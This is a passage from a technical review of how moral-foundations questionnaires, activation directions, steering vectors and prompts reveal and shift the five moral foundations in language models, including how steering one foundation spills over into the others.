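GPT-3.5 also scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty. But its cruelty scores correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility (+.40), while in people the correlation was negative (−.33), so it's hard to say what its higher average means.

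A good objection to this study, which Peereboom and colleagues partly concede, is that asking one model the same questions 400 times may be more like testing one person 400 times than testing 400 people. If so, the answers vary only by chance, and factor analysis has no differences in character to find. They reply that the correlations should still have had the right sign. That doesn't follow, because variation within one respondent need not resemble differences between respondents. For example, a typist may make more mistakes when speeding up, even if fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones. The study also covers personality rather than morality, in models that are now old. It shows that researchers can't assume the human factors apply to models, but not that models lack moral foundations.

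A second criticism is that a model's questionnaire answers may not match its other moral judgments. Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ-30 and the vignettes. The models were fairly consistent within each instrument, but their questionnaire answers contradicted their judgments of the vignettes. For example, a model might rate loyalty as very relevant to morality but hardly object to a betrayal.

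Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their advice. They gave 16 models 227 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event when the boss has deliberately left them out, and had GPT-4o judge which side the advice took. For all five foundations, the correlation between a model's score and its advice was weakly positive or negative.

This result is probably too pessimistic. The models gave similar advice, which left little variation for a questionnaire to predict. The share of advice that favoured authority, for instance, ranged only from 23 to 34 percent. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one loyalty dilemma, someone wonders whether to report an underperforming colleague to the manager. The study counts reporting as the loyal choice, but many people would call it disloyal. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model with a higher authority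 score will give more deferential advice.

Scores also depend on the language of the questions and on the model. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages and found considerable differences between languages. Kirgis found that larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller ones from the same company. The larger models rated violations of loyalty and authority less severely and violations of care and fairness more severely. This may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train into their models. A spillover matrix from a small model tested in English may therefore be a poor guide to spillover in a large model tested in Japanese.

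### Why use questionnaires anyway

Most of these criticisms concern what a score means on its own, but spillover is measured by changes in scores. Errors therefore bias the measurement only if they change with the intervention. If a model always rates a certain item one point too high, subtracting the score before the intervention from the score after it removes the error.

Score changes are an unreliable measure of steering effects near the ends of the scale. With the normal order, Gemma 4 starts at 34.7 out of 36 on both care and fairness. A push toward loyalty could lower these scores a lot but raise them by only 1.3 points, so the results would be biased toward a political profile even if the underlying effect were the same in both directions.

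A researcher can measure whether an intervention changes a model's answers to the questionnaire without deciding whether the model "has" a loyalty foundation. The human correlations come from the same items, so researchers can compare the model with people directly. Free-form advice would be closer to what users see, but nobody has comparable human data for it across all five foundations.

There is also some positive evidence. Across their 17 models, Jung and colleagues found that higher authority scores correlated with more benevolent sexism (.43) and higher fairness scores with less hostile sexism (−.37), as they do in people. With so few models, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

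### Checks for a spillover claim

A researcher who reports spillover should first show that the model passes the attention items both before and after the intervention, because the intervention can change how the model reads the scale. In the Norwegian study, a persona raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30 to about 98 percent, so part of any change in its reversed scores came from the model starting to follow the labels. The raw rating of the math item is also worth reporting, as an extra column in the matrix. If a loyalty prompt makes the model rate skill at math as more morally relevant, the prompt has probably raised all of the model's ratings.

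Researchers should measure the whole spillover matrix with the scale in both orders. Real spillover keeps its sign when the scale is reversed, while an effect caused by a preference for certain digits changes sign. Reversing the scale doesn't remove a tendency to agree with statements, since the labels still mean the same thing.

Vignettes are a useful second instrument because they ask how wrong an act is, so a readiness to agree affects the ratings less. They also include harmless breaches of convention, such as someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. Most of the models that Kirgis tested rated these breaches close to 0. If steering toward loyalty makes a model condemn the phone's owner, the model has become harsher in general. The second instrument should also differ from the material used to build the intervention. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language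 Models* builds its steering vectors from vignettes and measures their effect with the MFQ-2, which makes it less likely that shared wording explains the result.

The last check is a control intervention with no moral content. For a prompt, this could be an equally forceful instruction about punctuation, and for fine-tuning, the same number of posts about cooking. For a steering vector, it could be the difference between cheerful and gloomy descriptions of the weather, scaled to the same length. Tone is a concern because, on average, the loyalty vignettes in *Tracing Moral Foundations* are more positive than its morally neutral ones, and the authority vignettes are more negative. Abdulhai and colleagues ran something close to a control when they placed 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire to see how far the scores would drift. A researcher can subtract the average change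 under such controls from each row of the matrix, and should count as spillover only what exceeds the controls' usual range.

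## How models represent the five foundations

One way to predict spillover before giving a model a questionnaire is to examine its activations. If each foundation corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, the angle between two directions suggests how much steering along one will also shift the model along the other. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these directions. None found the two clusters of foundations to be nearly as strong as they are in human surveys, and the studies disagree on which foundations purity groups with.

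### From a foundation to a direction

In a small model such as OLMo-2 1B, the residual stream for one token holds 2,048 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Texts about loyalty produce points in a somewhat different region from other texts, and a direction for loyalty summarises that difference.

The most common recipe is the difference of means. Yu, Yi and colleagues used it in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, starting from about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation. They recorded the stream at the last token of each scene, averaged over the scenes, subtracted the average for a set of comparison scenes, and scaled the result to length 1:

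v = (mean for loyalty − mean for comparison) / (length of that difference)

The comparison scenes came either from the other foundations or from a set of breaches of convention with no moral content.

The other method uses a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·h + b from the activations h and labels the text moral if the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights w until the probe separates moral text from neutral text, and w then points perpendicular to the boundary between them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained such probes on three open models from the research institute Ai2. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence expressed the foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic.

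These probes reached almost perfect accuracy on new sentences for every foundation, even in early layers, though the test sets were tiny. Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, also decoded the foundations from activations, most easily in the middle layers. Activations therefore contain information about the foundations, but the foundations are not the main way a model sorts moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of moral sentences without using the labels, the clusters barely matched the five foundations.

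A single direction also combines many narrower concepts. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In one Llama model, they found separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress, and separate authority features for government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. A feature they assigned to purity responded to texts about the religious and moral education of Christian children. Strengthening that feature could plausibly affect care and authority too.

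### What the angle predicts

Let v_i and v_j be two directions of length 1, say for loyalty and authority. The model's position along v_j is the projection v_j·h, which we get by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. If a researcher adds a times v_i to the stream, the projection becomes:

v_j·(h + a v_i) = v_j·h + a (v_j·v_i) = v_j·h + a cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two directions. The projection on loyalty rises by a, so the projection on authority changes by cos θ times as much. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and negative for opposed ones. A table of cosines is therefore a predicted spillover matrix, in which each cosine estimates the ratio M_ij / M_ii. Researchers can compute this table without steering the model.

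Work on personality traits gives the idea some support. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a positive cosine similarity, and steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless. The increase in carelessness was 18 percent as large as the increase in nervousness.

If a shared direction causes spillover, making the vectors orthogonal might seem an obvious remedy. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried this with five personality traits. It removed the overlap but made steering much weaker, apparently because the shared part had contributed to the steering effect.

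### What the angle leaves out

The cosine formula is exact, but only for projections at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. A questionnaire score comes out at the other end of the model. Write the score for foundation j as a function f_j of the activations. For a small push, the first-order expansion in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives:

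f_j(h + a v_i) − f_j(h) ≈ a ∇f_j(h)·v_i

The gradient ∇f_j is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and it reflects everything the later layers do. The cosine argument uses v_j instead, the direction that separates texts about authority from other texts. The two directions may differ, since v_j might reflect mentions of police officers and headteachers while the model's answer to a question about obedience depends on something else. The gradient also changes as h changes, so the approximation gets worse as the push gets stronger.

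The cosine is also the same in both directions, but spillover may not be, because ∇f_j·v_i can differ from ∇f_i·v_j in size and even in sign.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well the cosine predicts the side effects of steering. They took 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, and steered three open models along the vectors for the behaviours that they could steer reliably. Another model then rated the output on all 67. Cosines explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs, which no symmetric measure such as the cosine can predict. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

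Estimating how a push changes over the next four or five layers, then reading the result with a separate probe for the affected behaviour, predicted side effects better than the cosine did. Predicted and measured side effects correlated at 0.27 to 0.39 with this method, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. For the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time.

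The cosine may predict spillover somewhat better on moral questionnaires. The dominant side effect in these experiments was a trade-off between long, elaborate replies and terse ones, which accounted for about 64 percent of the variance and can't appear when a model answers with one digit. But nobody has run the same test on the five foundations, so a cosine table is best treated as a rough first guess.

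Asymmetry also appears when researchers retrain a model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. The effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of B on A under ordinary fine-tuning on examples (a rank correlation of 0.18), and more strongly under reinforcement learning (0.56).

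The angle between two vectors can also depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two attributes could be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so a cosine measured at one layer only predicts the effect of steering at that layer.

### Telling Reddit posts apart

Yu and colleagues tested whether vectors built from tidy invented scenes also pick out the foundations in ordinary language. They took Reddit posts that annotators had confidently labelled with a single foundation, gave the model only the text, and projected its activations onto the vectors. They then measured how many standard deviations apart two groups of posts were. For two bell curves of equal width, this measure is the distance between the averages.

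The study covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven are base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven are their instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

In all seven base models, the vectors separated posts about each foundation from non-moral posts, but only weakly. The authority vector did best. In the median base model, a random authority post scored higher on it than a random non-moral post 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The loyalty vector did worst, at 56 percent. Both figures come from the layer with the clearest separation, so they somewhat overstate how well the vectors separate the posts.

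The distances between foundations are more informative about spillover. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, at 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they were 0.07 apart, so the two kinds of post overlapped almost completely. Purity and authority were 0.82 apart in that model.

In 12 of the 14 models, purity was separate from the other four foundations, although in human surveys it groups with loyalty and authority. Fairness groups with care in the surveys, but in 12 models it was closer to authority. The exceptions were the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-30B for purity and of Qwen2.5-32B for fairness. Most models therefore have three groups: care alone, purity alone, and fairness with loyalty and authority.

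If spillover followed this grouping, a push toward loyalty would raise authority and fairness but not purity or care. The cluster index would miss this completely. With ratios of 0.5 for authority and fairness and 0 for the other two, it comes to:

(0.5 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0

That is the same value as for no spillover at all.

These distances measure how well a model separates two kinds of post, which is different from the angle between two steering vectors, and nobody can convert one into the other without more data. A distance may be small only because a vector built from invented scenes works badly on Reddit, or large because of topic, if purity posts are more often about sex or religion. Yu and colleagues also took the largest distance across layers for each pair, so distances for different pairs can come from different layers. The 14 models are fewer independent cases than they seem,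 because they are seven pairs of models from four families that probably learned from much the same text.

### Angles between foundations in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between foundations, including liberty as a sixth. In the middle of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between two foundations was 0.26. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the foundations clearly share something. To check that the method alone hadn't produced this result, Reblitz-Richardson built probes the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality. The average cosine between these probes was 0.013.

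The foundations may share emotional charge rather than morality as such, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than the neutral sentences they are paired with. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this question open.

The following matrix shows the layer 7 cosines for the five foundations, read as predicted spillover ratios. The last two columns compare the matrix's cluster index with the one predicted from the Norwegian survey.

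| Target | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Cluster index | Norwegian index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

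Every ratio lies between 0.19 and 0.33, so the clusters are barely visible. This pattern looks most like a weak general factor, out of the four accounts of how the foundations are related. Under that account, steering any one foundation upward raises all the others by about a quarter as much.

Reblitz-Richardson also ran a formal test for the clusters, counting liberty as individualizing. For every way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three, the test subtracts the average cosine between the groups from the average cosine within them. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the one the theory predicts. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations out of six, but choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing loyalty, authority and purity, so only ten divisions are distinct. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.10.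 As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the test could not have confirmed the clusters at the usual threshold of 0.05, however strong they were.

The p-values in OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, but the size of the gap is more informative. The average cosine similarity within the groups exceeded the average between them by at most 0.007 in any of the 16 layers, and it was lower in about half of them.

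Part of this is due to liberty, which has a cosine of 0.32 with authority, perhaps because texts about both are full of orders and people who obey or defy them. The table above leaves liberty out, and its average cosine is 0.28 within the human clusters and 0.24 between them. Five foundations can be divided into a pair and a trio in ten ways, and the human division ranks second, narrowly behind the one that pairs care with purity and groups the other three. Each direction is computed from only 32 sentence pairs, so such small differences could easily be noise. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, the new directions at this layer had an average cosine of only about 0.82 with the originals.

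OLMo-2 1B may have a faint trace of the human clusters, but it is far weaker than in the survey data. The other two models, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE, had similar average cosines and no clearer sign of the clusters.

### Where purity belongs

Reblitz-Richardson gives full cosine tables for three layers of OLMo-2 1B. In all three, loyalty and authority are the closest pair among the five foundations, and fairness is closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues found both patterns in all or most of their models.

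The two studies' findings on purity seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found it isolated, while Reblitz-Richardson's clustering algorithm grouped it with care in 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both foundations concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. But care and purity are less similar than the average pair in all three cosine tables. The algorithm has to put every foundation in a cluster, so it may have grouped these two only because both are far from the rest. If so, care and purity are somewhat separate in both studies.

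The models still differ on purity and authority. Authority is the foundation closest to purity in OLMo-2 1B, which fits the binding cluster, but the two are far apart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of this difference may come from the measures, since directions with a cosine of 0.30 are still 73 degrees apart and the posts can therefore be easy to distinguish.

The results of a third study mostly agree with those of Yu and colleagues. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening, one with a virtuous ending and one with a wicked ending, such as volunteering at an animal shelter or ignoring the animals. They subtracted the average activation for the wicked endings from the average for the virtuous ones, added the resulting vector to Llama-3.1, and measured the effect with a probe for the virtue and vice of each foundation.

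The fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the reading for virtuous authority, as the grouping of these three would predict. The purity vector raised the probability of virtuous purity by 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the care vector on virtuous care. But every vector lowered the reading for impurity, so that reading was not isolated from the other foundations. Some of these side effects may occur only because the probe's ten probabilities must add up to 1, so a rise in one category forces a fall elsewhere. The effects are also changes inside the model, not in its answers.

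For the veterans' assistant, the studies agree that a loyalty vector will probably also shift the model toward authority. A shift toward purity is much less certain.

### What post-training changes

Developers usually train a base model further before they release it, first on example conversations and then with feedback on its answers. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version at the layer where the base model separated the foundation best. The effects of tuning depended on the model family.

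| Model | Change in separation from non-moral posts after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care up by 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | Purity up by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No change larger than 0.14 |
| Larger Qwen models | Mostly small decreases |

These changes are large relative to the base models' separations, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. A decrease at a fixed layer could mean that the clearest separation had moved to another layer. That probably doesn't fully explain the decreases in the Qwen2.5 models, because their highest separation at any layer was usually lower or about the same after tuning.

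Tuning also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. Posts about a foundation should score higher on its vector than non-moral posts do, but they scored lower in 33 percent of layers in the smaller base model and 25 percent in the larger one. After tuning, these figures fell to 4 and 3 percent. A vector from one of the reversed layers might push a model away from the foundation it is named after.

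*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked a set of general moral directions in one model, OLMo-3, throughout its training. The directions were built from three collections of moral texts, without a separate direction for each foundation. They settled during pretraining. Fine-tuning on example conversations then rotated them by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's directions), and they stayed there through the later stages of training.

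By the cosine argument, a vector from the base model would have about three quarters of its effect along the corresponding direction in the tuned model. If all the directions turned together, as Reblitz-Richardson's description of a rigid rotation implies, the angles between foundations would stay the same, and so would the predicted spillover. But the study didn't measure those angles, and the uneven changes that Yu and colleagues found make it risky to assume they stayed the same, so a cosine table should come from the version of the model being steered.

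### Text, training or baseline

The simplest explanation for this geometry is that models learn it from their training text, where people write about duty, country and rank together. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between foundations was 0.06 before training. With training only on text prediction, it rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

How a model represents the foundations also depends on the language, as expected if it learns them from text. Hu and colleagues found that probes trained on Chinese sentences recognised care in English 28 percentage points better than English-trained probes recognised it in Chinese. For virtuous purity, the English probes transferred better, by 30 points. They suggest that Chinese texts have a broader idea of care, shaped by Confucian benevolence. The angles between a model's foundations might therefore differ between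 the two languages, although nobody seems to have measured them.

Yu and colleagues also suggest that compliance training, which rewards a model for following rules and instructions, may draw fairness, loyalty and authority together. Such training may tighten this group in some models, but it can't have created the group. The three foundations did form an especially tight group in three of the tuned models, but loyalty and authority were already close in all seven base models, and Reblitz-Richardson's three models had no instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a tuned model, had the largest distance between loyalty and authority of all 14 models.

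The choice of baseline probably matters more than either study makes clear. Let m_k be the average activation for foundation k and n the average for breaches of convention. Subtracting n from each m_k leaves whatever sets moral text apart in general in all five vectors, so their cosines tend to be positive. Now subtract the average of the other four foundations instead, and let m̄ be the average of all five:

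m_k − (sum of the other four)/4 = (5/4)(m_k − m̄)

These five vectors add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine is c, the squared length of their sum is 5 + 20c, so c must be −0.25 in any model. A push toward loyalty with this baseline should therefore lower the other foundations on average, while a push with the other baseline, using the same activations, should raise them. Both predictions can be right because the two loyalty vectors are different interventions. The one used here removes general moral concern and leaves only priorities among the foundations, much as centring does with questionnaire scores.

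The studies may disagree over purity and authority partly because they used different comparisons. Reblitz-Richardson compared each foundation with neutral text, so the resulting directions include anything that moral texts have in common. Yu and colleagues compared the foundations directly with each other, which removes those shared features.

A poorly chosen baseline can make unrelated concepts look similar. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, about twice the figure for the moral foundations. The cosine also depends on how the directions are computed. In the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 with probe weights but 0.41 with differences of means.

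The choice of example texts may affect a foundation's direction more than anything else. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with difference-of-means directions from the original sentence pairs. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, with authority the lowest. This is partly because an average of five vignettes is noisy. But directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 when built from the original sentence pairs, so an authority direction can be more similar to a loyalty direction from the same texts than to an authority direction from other texts.

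## Prompting a model toward one foundation

Prompting is the easiest way to produce a row of the spillover matrix because it doesn't require access to a model's activations. Several teams have done something close to this since 2023, but none of the main studies lists the full set of scores. One shows them only in charts, others combine them into a single number, and another measures political opinions instead. Any spillover therefore has to be inferred from the details of each study.

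### Searching for the prompt that stands out

Abdulhai and colleagues used DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3 now several generations out of date. For each foundation, they wrote about five short prompts, such as "You are a team player" for loyalty, and kept the one that made the target foundation score highest on the MFQ-30 relative to the other four foundations. They then tested the selected prompts in a conversation where the model had to decide how much to donate to the charity Save the Children.

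| Target | Winning prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 ± 35 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 ± 17 |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 ± 6 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 ± 36 |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 ± 15 |
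| None | No prompt | $93 ± 15 |

The paper presents the five moral profiles as charts, without a table of scores, so it doesn't supply a spillover matrix, but it does describe two signs of spillover. Abdulhai and colleagues found no prompt that increased the model's weight on fairness without also increasing its weight on care. The prompt that worked best for purity, ahead of "You are religious" and "You believe in purity", came from the list they had written for authority, where it had seemed to express respect for rank. They suggest that care and fairness may be correlated in GPT-3's answers, as may authority and purity. Each pair falls within one of the human clusters.

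Some of this may come from the wording of the prompts. The fairness candidates included "You are an altruistic person", which is at least as much about care. The winning prompts also resemble particular questionnaire items. In one MFQ-30 item, people rate how much they agree that it's immoral for inheritance to make some children wealthy and leave others with nothing, and the winning fairness prompt is nearly an answer to it. Similarly, "You believe in traditional roles" is close to an authority item about the different roles of men and women. A search that scores prompts on the questionnaire will tend to find sentences like these, which can raise a score without changing much else about how the model judges right and wrong.

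### Why the search hides spillover

Choosing prompts by relative height favours those with little spillover, as two invented loyalty prompts show.

| Prompt | Change in loyalty | Average change in the other four | Gain in relative height | Average spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Prompt A raises loyalty more, but the search picks B. The search can also pick a prompt because it lowers the other foundations. "You believe that some people are more important than others" denies that everyone counts equally, so it may have lowered care and fairness, leaving purity high by comparison. The search therefore favours negative spillover over no spillover.

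Random error adds to the bias. Suppose five prompts for one foundation are equally good, and each of their scores contains independent random error with standard deviation s. The prompt with the greatest relative height will usually be one where the error raised the target score and lowered the others. On average, its target score will be too high by about 1.04s and the mean of its other scores too low by about 0.26s. If s is 0.3 points and the true changes are +1 for the target and +0.4 for the others, the measured changes will be about +1.31 and +0.32, so the ratio of the second to the first will be about 0.25 instead of 0.4.

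The search is also biased against finding the human clusters. A loyalty prompt that raises authority and purity by one point each loses half a point of relative height, so the search tends to discard prompts that would show the binding cluster. The same bias makes the failure to separate fairness from care more informative, because the search favored prompts that would separate them, although it covered only a handful of prompts.

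A researcher can avoid most of this bias by averaging over every prompt tried. If the study needs one prompt per foundation, the researcher can choose it with one questionnaire and measure spillover with a second that shares no wording with the first.

*IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a prompt. A model writes short first-person reflections for a trait, such as one of the five moral foundations, and then improves them over several rounds. The method rewards a reflection for being brief and for making the model's answers express the target trait, but in practice no part of the score penalises it for also raising the other foundations.

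They used the original questionnaire to improve the reflections. That questionnaire has no reverse-scored items, so a reflection that made the model agree with everything would have earned the top score on every foundation. The reflection they show for purity stresses unity as well as purity and reverence for nature, and unity sounds closer to loyalty.

The reflections improved results on the foundations they targeted. On the MFQ-2, which was not used in the search, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.5 to 9.3 out of 10. Bai and colleagues also used story openings designed to draw out violations of the target foundation, and the share of Qwen2.5-7B's continuations that violated it fell from 72 to 36 percent. The main results give a single MFQ-2 figure per model and method, with no scores for the untargeted foundations, so readers can't tell whether a reflection raised only its target or all five foundations.

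### What the donations show

In the donation test, GPT-3 donated 39 percent less under the care prompt than under the loyalty prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues ran the conversation 20 times per prompt. Each time, they calculated the average donation from the probabilities the model assigned to five amounts between $10 and $250.

The care prompt probably didn't make the model less generous to children. The model gave $93 with no prompt and $88 with the care prompt, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs. About nine tenths of the gap between the care and loyalty prompts comes from the loyalty prompt, which raised donations by more than half. The loyalty prompt mentions self-sacrifice, while the care prompt only asks the model not to cause harm, which doesn't require giving money. Because each foundation had only one prompt, there is no way to tell whether loyalty or the word "sacrifice"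 raised donations.

The test shows that a prompt chosen for its effect on a moral questionnaire can change behaviour elsewhere. It also bears on the political-profile account, in which a loyalty prompt makes a model answer like a conservative. When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was politically conservative, the average donation was $24, and the model refused to donate in about 70% of runs. The loyalty and authority prompts led to donations of $145 and $98, so GPT-3 did not respond to the loyalty prompt as it did to being told it was conservative.

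### Personas for a whole cluster

Andersen and Dichas took a broader approach in their Norwegian study. Instead of targeting one foundation, they wrote a persona for each cluster and placed it before the MFQ-30. They summarised the effect in one number:

contrast = (B_bind − B_ind) + (I_ind − I_bind)

B is the model's average score on the three binding foundations, and I is its average on the two individualizing ones. The subscript shows which persona the model had. Scores run from 6 to 36, so the largest possible contrast is 60. The contrast was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, the three models that had passed the attention check without a persona. Two of the models that failed the check had contrasts below 2.

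These effects are large. In Gemma 4, the two differences average 16.3 points, or 2.7 steps per item on a six-step scale. But the instructions called for much of this change. In translation, the binding persona defines what matters most morally as loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and traditions, and preserving what earlier generations built. That sentence covers both loyalty and authority, so if both rose, the model followed its instructions and neither increase counts as spillover.

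The personas also present the clusters as opposites. The binding persona puts the community ahead of individual wishes, and the individualizing persona puts the individual ahead of rules and group interests. The theory doesn't treat the clusters as opposites, so a fall in care under the binding persona might only reflect the persona's wording.

Only purity could have provided a real test of spillover within the cluster. The binding persona doesn't mention the body, disgust, chastity or God, although its respect for tradition touches on purity indirectly, so a large rise in purity would have been decent evidence of spillover. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* gives only the contrast for these two personas, however, and the contrast could reach 50 even if purity didn't change. It also compares the personas with each other rather than with the baseline,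 so it doesn't show which persona caused most of the difference.

Another of their personas describes an adult Norwegian on a survey panel who is somewhat better educated than average, grew up in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. It mentions no foundation. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's five scores were from the Norwegian averages, using a squared distance that gives less weight to a gap if people also tend to differ in that way. The persona cut this distance by 44 percent for Gemma 4, 62 percent for Qwen3-14B and 77 percent for Qwen3-8B.

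The models may have worked out a whole moral profile from the description of a person, or they may only have given less extreme answers because the persona was described as moderate. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B had both started well above the Norwegian averages on some foundations, so less extreme answers would have brought them closer to those averages, whatever they had learned about Norway. Testing a persona described as a moderate Egyptian would help to separate these explanations.

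### Prompts that name an identity

A prompt can name a group instead of a foundation, which changes the whole moral profile at once. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a liberal or conservative identity and asked them to justify moral judgments. The justifications shifted to suit the identity. Simmons measured all five foundations by counting words from moral dictionaries rather than using a questionnaire. A model can use the word "tradition" more often without rating tradition as more important, so these counts aren't comparable with the scores in a spillover matrix.

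*Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) comes closer because it gives the questionnaire itself to open-weight models, under a neutral baseline and three political personas. This kind of design can show how all five scores change between a left-wing and a right-wing persona. It still doesn't produce a row of the matrix, because no persona targets a single foundation, but the changes can serve as a reference profile. If a loyalty prompt and a conservative prompt change the five scores in the same proportions, the model may be treating loyalty as a sign of conservatism.

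Any such comparison depends on how accurately the model represents the group. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the gaps between GPT-3's five foundation scores and the average scores of conservatives in a study of anonymous online participants. The total was 1.23 points with no prompt and 2.44 with the conservative prompt, so telling the model to be conservative made it less like real conservatives. This was mainly because the prompted model rated fairness much lower, although human conservatives value it highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

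*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) later found the same tendency, using questionnaire answers from 919 people with known party affiliations and data from a large American election survey. The models often exaggerated the positions of Democrats and Republicans, and did so more than human respondents did.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues studied nationality rather than politics. They asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 90,000 people. The study covers every foundation and, like the MFQ-2, divides fairness into equality and proportionality. The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

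If a loyalty prompt works by making the model imagine a loyal person, the other four scores will reflect the model's idea of such people, including these errors. Exaggerated party differences would make care and fairness fall too far. A tendency to underestimate purity would instead weaken spillover within the binding cluster, because purity would rise too little when loyalty rose.

### From one foundation to political opinions

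The most systematic experiment with single-foundation prompts measured political positions instead of the foundations. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to endorse or reject one foundation at a time by giving them answers to the six questions for that foundation, all agreeing or all disagreeing. Each model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

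The table shows the average position after endorsing a foundation minus the average position after rejecting it. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or toward authoritarianism. In the first two columns, the model answered for itself. In the other columns, it predicted another person's answers or, acting as a political strategist, chose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter.

| Foundation | Economic, own answers | Social, own answers | Social, predicting a person | Social, appealing to a voter |
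|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −4.8 | −5.6 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | +6.6 | +8.3 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | +7.5 | +9.3 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | +5.3 | +7.1 |

The clusters found in humans also appeared clearly when the models answered for themselves. Prompting for care and prompting for fairness moved the models in directions within 2 degrees of each other on the two-dimensional map. The directions for loyalty, authority and purity were within 16 degrees of one another. The political-profile account predicts this pattern.

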